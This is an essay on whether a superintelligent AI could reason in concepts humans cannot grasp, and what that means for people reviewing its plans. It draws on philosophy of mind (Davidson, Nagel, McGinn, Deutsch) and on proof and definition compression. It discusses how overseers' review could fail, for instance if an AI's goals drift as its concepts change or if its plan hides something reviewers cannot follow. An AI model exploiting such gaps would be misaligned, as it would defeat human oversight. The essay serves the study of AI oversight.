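# Superintelligent AI that reasons in concepts humans cannot grasp: the limits of human understanding of machine plans

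## What would it mean for an AI to think in concepts we cannot grasp?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far outdo people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Many proposals for keeping such a system safe assume that someone will review its plans before it acts on them. This review could fail if the system reasons with concepts its overseers lack. They could then read every line of its reasoning and still not know what it was about to do. Philosophers and AI researchers both study whether this could happen and how much people could check if it did, and the two fields share a few terms.

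A concept is a reusable way of sorting or describing things that a mind or model relies on when it predicts, infers or plans. A person who thinks that birds fly uses the concepts of birds and flying, and can use either again in other thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and warns that philosophers agree on little beyond that. In *Concepts*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024) describes them more narrowly as the recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. On that account, whether a machine has concepts would depend on whether it is conscious. The definition used here applies either way. A conceptual scheme is all the concepts a thinker has, together with the ways of combining them.

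An AI model computes with numbers, and a representation is a pattern in those numbers that reliably tracks something and affects what the model does. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative in tone. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) recommends giving such a unit a new name, because people who call it "sentiment" will tend to assume that it matches the human concept, and it probably does not. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal states represent and how they produce its behaviour. Chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, is the easiest part of its reasoning for people to read, but familiar words in that text may stand for unfamiliar concepts.

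### Faster, more numerous, or better

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three forms of it.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. *Would Super-Human Machine Intelligence Really Be Super-Human?* (Larrey, 2017) quotes Bostrom's example of a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon at ten thousand times normal speed, and do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day at a million times. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints a passage in which a friend of such a mind drops a teacup, and the mind has time to order a new one, read a couple of papers and take a nap while the cup is falling. A collective superintelligence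 consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking.

Only quality superintelligence directly raises the question of concepts we cannot grasp. A faster mind might write a thesis in an afternoon, but an examiner could still spend a month studying it. A vast crowd of humanlike researchers would produce too many papers to read, but each would be in human terms. Bostrom's examples suggest that quality superintelligence is different. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the researcher Kaj Sotala highlights Bostrom's example of animals that never reach human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors". These animals get the lessons and the evidence but do not form the concept.

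But *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, reports his view that each form of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others. A mind that was only faster than ours might, after a few subjective millennia, develop concepts that no human had had time to form.

Larrey himself thinks that speed gives a machine no understanding at all. He relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rule-books. Whether Larrey is right makes little difference here, because a plan can work even if the machine that produced it understands nothing, and the people who have to approve the plan are in the same position either way.

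### Four barriers to understanding

"Humans cannot understand it" can describe four quite different situations, and what an overseer can do depends on which of them holds.

People may be unable to follow a machine's reasoning because it is too long or too fast, even if they understand every concept in it. No one person could add up by hand all the receipts that a supermarket chain prints in a year, though the task requires only ordinary addition. In such cases, overseers can split the work among many people, check a random sample, or give it to a program simple enough to trust.

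A concept may also be new to people but learnable. Children under about five tend to confuse how much juice is in a glass with how high it stands, so they overestimate the juice in a tall, thin glass. They stop making this mistake once they learn volume as a separate concept. When novelty is the only barrier, people have to learn the AI's concept before they can check its reasoning. After that, they can check it as usual, but the only available teacher may be the AI they are checking.

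The time needed to learn a concept is a separate barrier. A patient who wanted to judge a surgeon's plan for herself would need about a decade of medical training, which is too long to wait for the operation. If the training took three hundred years, no person could finish it, even if every lesson was within human ability. Overseers could try dividing the subject among specialists, as medicine does, but this works only if each part is small enough for one person to understand. A concept that is useful only because it connects a great many things might be impossible to divide this way.

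Finally, human minds may be inherently unable to grasp some concepts, a limit philosophers call cognitive closure. A dog can learn that a suitcase in the hall means its owner is leaving, but no training will teach it that the owner will be back a week on Tuesday. If some machine concepts are similarly beyond people, then teaching, patience and division of labour will not help people understand them. People could then check a plan only in ways that don't require understanding the concept, such as watching the results or testing the plan against a requirement stated in other terms.

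In practice, it would be hard to tell whether a concept is beyond human understanding, would take more time or effort to learn than people can give, or is quite learnable but badly explained. In all three cases, students would keep failing to learn it.

### Chimpanzees, Flatland and chess

Popular discussion tends to go straight to closure, on the analogy that AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the analogy common and cites a 2017 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used it against the AI researcher François Chollet. Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* gives the example of a chimpanzee that sees a skyscraper and takes it for part of nature, able neither to build one nor to grasp that people did. Even with a million years and the best human teachers, the article argues,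 chimpanzees would not learn enough quantum mechanics to build a particle accelerator. Because humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, it would be strange if the ceiling on understanding had disappeared altogether in the few million years that separate them. The article also presents the opposing view, which it associates with the physicist David Deutsch, that once a species has brains that compute in a general way, a good enough teacher could eventually explain anything to it.

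Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks the chimpanzee comparison is misleading. Modern humans differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and physics at all, and going from none to some is a step that can't be repeated. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, which people are capable of. The earliest humans, Vinding adds, presumably had much the same capacity to learn as we do, but they could not have followed a physics lecture because the culture that could have taught them did not yet exist. They faced novelty and considerable effort of learning, rather than the closure that chimpanzees face. The analogy supports the claim that we face closure only if our position is more like the chimpanzee's than the early human's.

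This is a good reason not to assume that the chimpanzee case applies to humans. It is a weaker reason to think that no further step of similar size exists, since creatures without language could not have noticed what they lacked.

Vinding also cites chess ratings as evidence that the best humans are not so far from perfect play. The highest human rating on record is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3600. That gap of some 700 points is much smaller than the gap of about 2500 between a beginner and the champion. But ratings measure who wins, and a moderate lead in strength can evidently go with a large gap in comprehension. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) points out that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why a chess engine ranks one move above another, and that people trust the move because the engine wins.

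*Are human brains universal* takes a position close to Deutsch's, that humans could apparently accomplish anything useful that a superintelligence could, given the expected lifetime of the universe. If so, this counts against cognitive closure, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to understand a plan, and no overseer has the lifetime of the universe to devote to one.

*The Problem of Alien Concepts* (Sotala, 2015) shifted the discussion from how clever a mind is to what its concepts consist of. Following the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, the paper treats concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities. "Blue", for example, is a region in a space of hue, saturation and brightness. Learning a concept may mean marking off a new region in a space one already has, which is fairly easy, or it may require a whole new dimension. An AI that gave itself new kinds of sense or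 thought might add dimensions that people do not have.

Sotala gives the example of Flatland, a two-dimensional world where someone has drawn a rectangle and declared the inside forbidden. When the inhabitants discover height, the rule doesn't settle whether the forbidden area extends upward forever or has a roof, because its author was thinking in two dimensions and the question only arises in three. A similar question arose when aeroplanes arrived and courts had to decide how far up a landowner's property went.

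Alien concepts matter for safety because an agent's goals are specified in terms of its model of the world, as *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) explains. A machine that maximises paperclips needs something in its model that counts as a paperclip, and if its concepts shift, the goal may shift with them. In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, Sotala (2015) suggested that an AI might redraw its old concepts in whatever way best served rewards defined over its old model of the world. Similarly, a physicist who learns that location is not a fundamental notion in quantum mechanics does not then step out of a sixth-floor window, because the old concept still serves what the physicist cares about. Sotala offered this as a hope and left the mechanism vague. Even if it kept the AI faithful to its old goal, it would not help overseers understand the new concepts well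 enough to confirm this.

Participants in a later online debate asked the more basic question of whether the idea of creations inaccessible to human minds is coherent. Chess gives some reason for doubt, since superhuman programs play the same game as humans and good players can follow much of their play. One participant offered a counterexample in endgame databases, which record the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. When such a database plays out a forced mate in fifty moves, none of the concepts chess players use, such as the fork (one piece attacking two), explains the sequence.

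The example has two weaknesses. The tables' contents may have no explanation that any mind could find, however intelligent, just as there may be no explanation for why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. Programs also build these tables by exhaustive search, which is infeasible for problems as open-ended as designing a machine or a medicine. The debate did not settle the more important question of whether such problems contain shortcuts that a better mind could find but people could not follow. It did produce an argument that the idea is coherent. Suppose a machine composed music that sounded like static to people. If other algorithms could compress the static or predict how it continued, people would know that it had structure, even if they could never hear that structure themselves.

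Another participant gave the example of a war between sixteenth-century Britain and today's United States. Someone from the sixteenth century could perhaps have learned how a nuclear bomb works from good textbooks, but that would not help an army that had not read them.

### Strange rather than higher

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption, implicit in talk of ceilings and staircases, that minds can be ranked in a single order from lower to higher. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and any weighting of them into a single score is arbitrary. AI is likely to be strange compared with the human intelligence we are used to, combining superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes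 within the same domain.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's most telling case concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a classifier label it wrongly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that are really in the data but that people do not perceive. This is evidence against critics who took the errors as proof that classifiers had learned nothing real. It also shows that a system can depend on something invisible to us without being generally superior to us. Hewitt and colleagues similarly treat human and machine concepts as overlapping sets, each containing things the other lacks, although they mostly assume this.

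If this is right, overseers should expect gaps in their understanding to appear in unexpected areas, and well before any machine is superintelligent. But the objection only partly removes the worry. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. If reviewers cannot follow the virology in a machine's plan for a new virus, they cannot understand the plan, even if the machine performs poorly in other fields.

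### Predicting, understanding, verifying

Someone who receives a plan from a machine may want to predict what will happen if it goes ahead, understand why it should work, or verify that it meets a stated requirement. A person who understands the plan can challenge it, extend it and notice when its reasons no longer apply.

People can often predict, understand or verify something without being able to do all three. An amateur playing a chess engine can predict that she will lose, but not which move it will make next. Geologists understand earthquakes fairly well but cannot predict the day one will come. Anyone can verify a finished sudoku by checking its rows, columns and boxes, without knowing how the solver got there. *The Industrialization of Research* describes a future science in which AI systems supply theories that predict experimental results very accurately but that no human understands.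 Scientists could use such a theory but would not know when it was about to fail.

Prediction can also serve as a test of understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) treats a machine concept as any property that some function of the machine assigns to an input, or to an input and output together. Its examples range from "the machine refuses to answer" to "superhuman chess strategy concept 37". For an input x and output y, the machine's value is c = f(x, y). A person who has studied the concept sees a new example and guesses the value, ĉ. Her understanding is measured by how often ĉ equals c. This test can be run in practice, but a person can pass it by using a rule of thumb that may fail without warning on cases unlike the ones she practised on.

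*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that it is useful to know that we cannot understand an advanced AI. At a minimum, overseers who know they cannot follow a plan can stop pretending to review it, and either refuse it or look for a way to verify it.

Verification is attractive against all four barriers because nobody has to follow the reasoning. But people have to write the requirement, and they can write it only in concepts they have. A Flatlander could check every point of a route that lies on the plane, confirm that none is inside the forbidden rectangle, and not know that part of the route passes above the plane.

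## Could there be concepts that no human could ever understand?

Flatland works because readers can see both the plane and the space above it. Nobody has a comparable view of the limits of human thought. Anyone who gave an example of a concept no human can grasp would have to grasp it first, so philosophers have had to argue without an example about whether such concepts are possible. Some think the idea becomes incoherent when anyone tries to spell it out, while others think it follows almost trivially from the human brain being a finite organ with a particular structure.

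### Davidson's argument from translation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that the idea of concepts no human could ever understand is incoherent. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) responded to writers such as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who had said that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds". Davidson noticed that these writers always described the foreign world in ordinary modern prose. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", and then explained in English what sample Hopi sentences meant.

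Davidson tied concepts to language. On his account, two people share a conceptual scheme if one person's language can be translated into the other's. Speakers with a radically different scheme would then have a language we could not translate at all, and Davidson asked how we could ever know that we had met such speakers. Speaking requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. We can hardly attribute those to a creature unless we can translate what it utters, so if we can't, we have little reason to think it is talking at all.

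He considered a way around this. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian would then seem to be a language we could not understand. But our only evidence would be a Saturnian's words, which we took to mean "I am translating Plutonian", and we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly. Someone who relies on one AI to explain what another AI is thinking would face the same doubt.

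Davidson then looked for a way to identify a language without relying on translation. He found two candidates in the literature, which were that a conceptual scheme organises the world (or experience) or that it fits it. Only a collection of things can be organised. You can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it would be baffling to be told to organise the closet itself and leave them alone. And anyone who can see that speakers of another language sort the same shoes differently has already translated much of what they say. A theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be, in his phrase, "largely true but not translatable".

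Davidson denied that we understand this combination. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed a test, Convention T, for any account of truth in a language L. The account must yield, for every sentence s of L, a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p

where p translates s into the language of the person giving the account. For German, one such statement is: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson took this test to capture our best intuition about truth. Since the test relies on translation, he concluded that we have no separate idea of truth to apply to sentences we cannot translate.

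That left languages we can translate in part. An interpreter who starts out knowing only which sentences a speaker accepts has to assume that the speaker is right about most things, because otherwise the interpreter could not begin to work out what any sentence means. If a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires "that handsome yawl", the friend has either mistaken the boat or uses the word differently, and the interpreter picks whichever explanation makes better sense of everything else. The same choice is open wherever people seem to differ, so no evidence could force us to say that others have different concepts rather than just different beliefs.

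Davidson's appeal to Tarski looks like the weakest step in his argument. Convention T requires a translation into the language of whoever gives the account, and a Plutonian could give a good account of Plutonian truth to other Plutonians. English speakers could not write that account, but it doesn't follow that Plutonians have nothing true to say. Davidson would probably answer that "true" is our word here, and that we have no right to apply it to sentences we cannot state. Much of the dispute is about whether we can apply it that way.

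His first premise also fits AI systems badly. A model can rely on a pattern in its numbers that never appears in anything it writes. Researchers can test whether the pattern matters by altering it and seeing if the model's behaviour changes, so they can have evidence of a concept, in the sense used here, without evidence of speech. A follower of Davidson might refuse to call the pattern a concept, but the overseer would still have the same difficulty.

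More importantly, Davidson accepted that one language may contain simple predicates that match none in another, and that we can recognise such gaps as long as we can translate what surrounds them. If a model trained mostly on human writing has concepts we lack, the gaps would presumably be of this kind. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, imagine a feature inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise, to a deceptive cadence in music (a chord sequence that seems about to close and then doesn't), to an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and to a late branch that changes a program's result. People might call this "violated expectation", but the model could be tracking something more exact that they have no concept for. Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out, and a single such concept could lead an overseer to misread a plan.

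### Nagel's reply and the child at the chessboard

Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reconstructs the exchange. Nagel took Davidson to hold that people could conceive of anything that exists, now or after learning more, without any dramatic improvement in their mental faculties. He thought this "crazily self-important given what small and contingent pieces of the universe we are". His counterexample was a group of people whose mental age stays at nine, and who will never conceive of some things that the rest of us can. There might likewise be beings who can conceive of things that we never will.

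Nagel's example is a good reply to the complaint about stretching the word "true". The people in it know what it is for something to exist or to be true, and those general ideas apply to theorems they will never understand. A philosopher among them who argued as Davidson does would wrongly conclude that it made no sense to speak of truths they could not state. The argument seems no stronger when ordinary adults make it.

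Edward thinks Nagel has not answered Davidson. Nagel explains why most people find it plausible that some things are beyond our understanding, but he never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward compares this to answering a determinist by explaining why belief in free will is intuitive. The complaint is fair, but if the appeal to Tarski is as weak as it looks, Nagel loses little by not addressing it.

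Edward's own example may be more useful. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign because the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. Both players try to explain the checkmate, first in words and then on the board, but the child cannot follow and never will. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as a king and a move. So a person can be unable to understand a truth that their language can express. Even if Davidson is right that we can translate every sentence of every language, there might still be translated sentences that none of us could understand.

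The child could still check the claim. The losing player gets three replies before the mating move. With thirty legal replies each time, there would be 27,000 lines of play. At a minute per line, the child could confirm in about 450 hours that they all end in checkmate. The child would then know that the resigning player was right without understanding why.

### Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn on built-in limits

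The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached the opposite conclusion from Davidson by considering minds instead of languages. Fodor (1983) used "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's structure limits which problems people can solve, and hence what they can know. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) says he held that every finite cognitive system has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". *Epistemic boundedness* (1993), a reply to Fodor, adds that, besides missing concepts, limits could come from how a mind combines its concepts, which hypotheses occur to it, or the hardware it runs on.

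Fodor's argument is persuasive, but it applies to every finite system, including any AI, and it doesn't show where the limits lie. Oversight depends on whether a machine could grasp concepts that humans can't. Fodor's premises support only the conclusion that two systems with different built-in structures will probably have different limits. There is no particular reason to expect that humans could grasp every concept the machine could.

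Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which they never can. Science, in his view, depends on a "science-forming faculty" that is part of human biology, and he considered it a truism that such a faculty has limits. The psychologist Steven Pinker added that natural selection is economical and would not have produced brains able to understand the whole universe if our ancestors could reproduce without them.

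Boudry and colleagues test this kind of reasoning on a case where the answer is known. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and noted that humans had evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. The aliens might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time. Yet human biology has hardly changed since then, and physicists now teach the subject. The story shows that a brain's evolutionary history is a poor guide to what a person can learn. But the example is a selected one, because people can look back only on ideas they eventually mastered, and those would not include a permanent mystery.

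Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure", and *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out what it requires. The obstacle to understanding must lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe what is beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any creature in our position would share it. The obstacle must also exist in principle and be complete. McGinn believed that people are cognitively closed to the link between brain and consciousness, and to the nature of free will and the self. He conjectured that we understand things only by breaking them into simple elements that interact according to laws, and that conscious states cannot be broken down this way.

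Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn's evidence is mostly bewilderment. When he considers how brain tissue produces experience, "the head spins in theoretical disarray". They distinguish representational closure, which is being unable to find the true theory, from psychological closure, which is having the theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. Quantum mechanics may be an example of psychological closure without representational closure, because physicists predict the behaviour of particles very accurately with a theory that many of them say they cannot picture.

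Boudry and colleagues give a simpler case, the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Anyone can work out how many corners a tesseract has, even though nobody can visualise one. Sliding a square through a third dimension doubles its 4 corners to make a cube's 8, and sliding the cube through a fourth dimension doubles them again, to 16. The cube's 12 edges are also doubled, and each of its 8 corners traces out a new edge as it moves, which gives 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

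If machine concepts turned out like this, people could calculate with them but would lack intuition for them. Boudry and colleagues describe how a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert often senses that a conclusion is wrong before working through it. That ability would be valuable to a person reviewing a machine's plan. The experts were once beginners, which gives some reason to hope that people could develop a similar intuition for machine concepts.

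### Bare brains and equipped ones

Boudry and colleagues mainly object that Chomsky and McGinn consider a single brain with no help. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have instruments that turn it into something they can see. Writing similarly extends memory. Scientists could not work out how the climate behaves in their heads, so they use equations and computers. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, though the physicists collectively do.

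These aids also build on one another. Isaac Newton explained how a planet orbits the sun by comparing it to a cannonball fired horizontally from a very high mountain. Once people were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could explain the atom as a small solar system. Boudry and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance where this process stops, because anyone who claims that a question is permanently beyond human understanding would have to show that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, could ever help. They expect that if human inquiry does reach a limit, progress will slow gradually rather than stop suddenly, with each advance taking more effort than the last.

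The burden of proof they describe seems right for a claim about all future science. It is less comforting for someone who has to judge a machine's plan, because a concept that would take two hundred years to understand might as well be incomprehensible if the decision is due in a few months.

Another problem is deciding which tools count as extensions of the mind. Climate scientists wrote the equations that their computers solve and know what each term stands for, but nobody wrote down the concepts inside a trained AI model. If such a model counts as an extension of its users' minds, then by definition they can represent whatever it represents. That makes the optimistic claim true, but it doesn't help people who are trying to check that model.

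### Universal computers and universal explainers

David Deutsch goes further than Boudry and colleagues. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* quotes his view that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". He therefore calls people universal explainers.

This rests on a result that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He showed that one such machine can do whatever any other does, given a description of the other machine and enough tape and time. A person with pencil and paper can also follow a table of rules. If every mind, human or artificial, carries out some computation, then a patient enough person could work through every step of any mind's thinking. Other minds could then outdo ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology.

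Boudry and colleagues use the comparison more cautiously. Animals may be unable to think about some subjects, just as an adding machine can only add, while human thought may be open-ended, like a universal computer. If so, a dog's failure to learn about prime numbers is weak evidence that humans have similar limits.

The argument goes wrong at the last step, where it treats carrying out a computation as understanding it. A language model with a hundred billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does about two hundred billion additions and multiplications for each word it produces, by the usual rule of thumb. A person who did one of these every ten seconds would need more than sixty thousand years to produce one word. With unlimited time and paper, the person would eventually finish and know what the next word was, but would have no idea why the model produced it.

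The man in Searle's Chinese Room is in this position, since he follows the rule-books without learning Chinese. One traditional reply is that the man and his books together understand it. Even if they do, the person who has to approve an AI's plan would still be like the man alone, who copies out symbols without understanding them.

Nagel's example of people whose mental age stays at nine shows the same difficulty more clearly. An ordinary nine-year-old can follow a table of rules with pencil and paper, so these people are universal in exactly Turing's sense, yet they never understand advanced mathematics. Universality therefore can't be what allows other adults to understand it, and it doesn't guarantee that those adults can understand anything else.

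Deutsch could answer that he means the ability to create explanations, which is more than following rules. People may well have that ability without limit, but Turing's theorem does not show it. He could also say that a person with enough extra memory, connected directly to the brain, would grasp the concept and not merely process it. Edward points out that somebody improved that much would no longer be one of "us" as Nagel uses the word. Such improvement might be a way out of closure, but needing it suggests that people were closed to the concept to begin with.

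Even a strong belief in universality leaves open whether humans could understand every concept in practice. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram holds that almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple, including the weather, performs computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. He concludes that some process could in principle translate between any two such systems. Whether anyone can do this in practice is what he calls "the big question", and he suspects that the weather may be too different from us for us to understand.

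### An argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues instead try to count the concepts that descriptions leave out. A network's internal state at any moment is a list of numbers. Let Z be the set of all its possible states. Each property of these states, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the subset of Z whose states have that property. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may include mathematics or computer code.

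Anyone could list all the finite strings in order, starting with the shortest. The properties that have descriptions therefore also form a list, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Now treat Z as infinite, as mathematicians usually do, and choose an endless sequence of different states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Let Q be the property that s₁ has exactly when it lacks P₁, that s₂ has exactly when it lacks P₂, and so on down the list. Q differs from every property on the list in at least one place, so no description on the list picks it out. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it implies that there are vastly more properties than descriptions. (It may seem that the recipe has just described Q. But it does so by referring to everything the language can express, and a language that could do this about itself would run into contradiction.)

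The proof is sound, but it has much less to do with human understanding than it first appears. One reason, which Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, is that a real network stores its numbers to limited precision. It therefore has some finite number N of states and 2^N properties, and someone could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Such a description exists even if the list is far too long to write out. Twenty numbers of sixteen bits each allow 2^320 states, or about 10^96, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and large models work with thousands of numbers at every step.

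The counting argument applies to anyone who uses finite descriptions, so a superintelligence that wrote down its thoughts in finite strings would also leave almost every subset of an infinite Z undescribed. The same proof shows that almost every possible position of a swinging door has no finite description, which doesn't mean that doors involve concepts humans can't understand.

The proof also does not show that any model uses such a property. Pierucci and colleagues say that most properties are arbitrary ways of dividing up the space of states, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model relies on. They give the example of the point halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. That point exists geometrically, but it is of interest only if the model uses it.

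When a model treats two groups of states differently, its code and parameters together form a finite description of the difference. For a model with a hundred billion parameters at two bytes each, that description is a file of about two hundred gigabytes. No real model could therefore use a distinction that has no finite description. A model might still use a distinction whose shortest description is much too long for a person to take in, but that limit would come from human memory and lifespan, which the counting argument does not cover.

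Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument elsewhere in the same work. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. The proofs depend on conditions such as continuity, but none requires that people can understand the function. Training on human text should give a model many human concepts, but it also favours anything else that helps with prediction. It is therefore reasonable to expect some unfamiliar concepts, though this does not settle whether people could learn them.

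### How much of each case survives

Strict closure, where no amount of teaching or equipment would ever let people grasp a concept, is coherent but unproved. Nagel's example shows that it is coherent, and Davidson's argument does not overturn this. But nobody has identified a particular concept and shown that people could never acquire it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Boudry and colleagues quote, thought that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has already begun the investigation that might answer it. This is some evidence against McGinn, who could say quite precisely what puzzled him, but it is weaker evidence against concepts so remote that people have never been puzzled by them.

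These arguments do little to refute practical closure. Davidson's argument concerns what we can translate, but the example of the child at the chessboard shows that a person can have the translation and still not understand. The universality argument assumes unlimited time. The argument from tools and teamwork is the strongest optimistic one, but it concerns what humanity might eventually manage to understand.

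An AI might one day tell its overseers that they cannot understand some concept in its plan. They would be in the position of the English speaker listening to the Saturnian. They could not rule out that a clear explanation would reveal something in the plan that they would refuse.

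## What makes one set of concepts more powerful than another?

A machine could leave its overseers far behind without using a single concept that is closed to people in principle. Its conceptual scheme would only have to be much more productive than theirs, meaning that it could state and solve the same problems in far fewer steps. Numerals are a familiar case. Roman numerals and ordinary ones name the same whole numbers, and anyone can convert between them. But a schoolchild can multiply 347 by 268 with nine small products from a memorised table and some adding, and there is no comparably simple routine for CCCXLVII times CCLXVIII. Even the answer, 92,996, comes out as ninety-two Ms followed by CMXCVI. (Romans did such sums on a counting board with a column for units, one for tens and so on, so they had place value on the board but not in their writing.)

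The advantage comes from reuse. Roman numerals need a new letter for each new size, and the largest letter is M, whereas place value covers every size with ten digits and one rule about columns. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a model for mathematics in general. If we start with tally strokes and add names for ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, any number below a million takes at most 54 symbols (nine of each of six kinds), while strokes alone could take as many as 999,999. Every nine additional symbols multiply the range by ten, so the range grows exponentially with the length of the expression.

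### Thirty definitions on one page

People build concepts on one another in much the same way. Suppose a first definition stands for two copies of some basic symbol, a second for two copies of the first, and so on up to a thirtieth. All thirty fit on one page. Unfolding means replacing a defined concept by its definition, again and again, until only familiar terms remain. Unfolding the thirtieth definition gives

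2^30 = 1,073,741,824

basic symbols. Someone who read five symbols a second, day and night, would need about 6.8 years to get through them.

The thirty definitions contain all the information in the long text. In this toy case a reader could skim the long text, since it is one symbol repeated a billion times. Real definitions are harder to skim when written out in full, because the repeated parts appear in different contexts.

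Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in the programming language Lean, gives rough figures for real mathematics. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, so every term has an exact definition that a program can unfold. Aksenov and colleagues unfolded the whole library, expanding lemmas and theorems as well as definitions. Each extra layer roughly doubled the unfolded length, just as in the toy case. Yet before unfolding, the entries at the top were about as long as those at the bottom. The most extreme entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unfolded to about 10^104 terms, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) puts the longest proof at about 600 lines before unfolding.

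There are fewer layers if only definitions are counted. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) finds a median of 7 layers for ordinary definitions and a maximum of 60. The ten deepest all belong to measure theory, the general theory of length, area and probability.

No set of definitions can shorten everything. There are 2^100 strings of a hundred binary digits, but fewer than 2^91 strings of ninety digits or less, so under any naming system, fewer than one string in 500 can have a name that saves even ten digits. Aksenov and colleagues prove a related result for strings where order matters and the symbols are otherwise unconstrained: a moderate supply of new names extends the reach by at most a constant factor. They conclude that human mathematics is a small and unusually compressible part of all valid deduction. But Mathlib's contributors wrote about subjects where their definitions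 worked well, so the data can't show whether other definitions would reveal structure in regions that look patternless to people.

### Proofs without lemmas

Lemmas shorten arguments, just as definitions shorten statements. A lemma is an intermediate result that you prove once and then use as often as needed. Suppose a climber can always get from one rung of a ladder to the next. To show that she can reach rung 1,024 from the ground, you could list 1,024 single steps, or you could use ten lemmas. The first proves that she can climb two rungs from any starting point, the second uses the first twice to prove that she can climb four, and each later lemma doubles the number again.

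*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves this pattern for a sequence of theorems. The shortest proof of the nth theorem is longer than 2^n without lemmas, but its length grows only in proportion to n with them. The paper's algorithm finds the lemmas automatically, but it needs the long proof as input, so it can't be used when that proof is too long to write down.

In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that a mechanical procedure can remove the lemmas from any proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* explains that this can make a proof exponentially longer if the logic has no "all" or "some". If it has them, the growth can be far worse, as Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each showed in 1979. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) describes Statman's sequence of theorems,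 in which the nth theorem has a proof with lemmas whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of n, but the length of the proofs without lemmas is not bounded by 2^n, 2^(2^n) or any taller stack of exponentials of fixed height.

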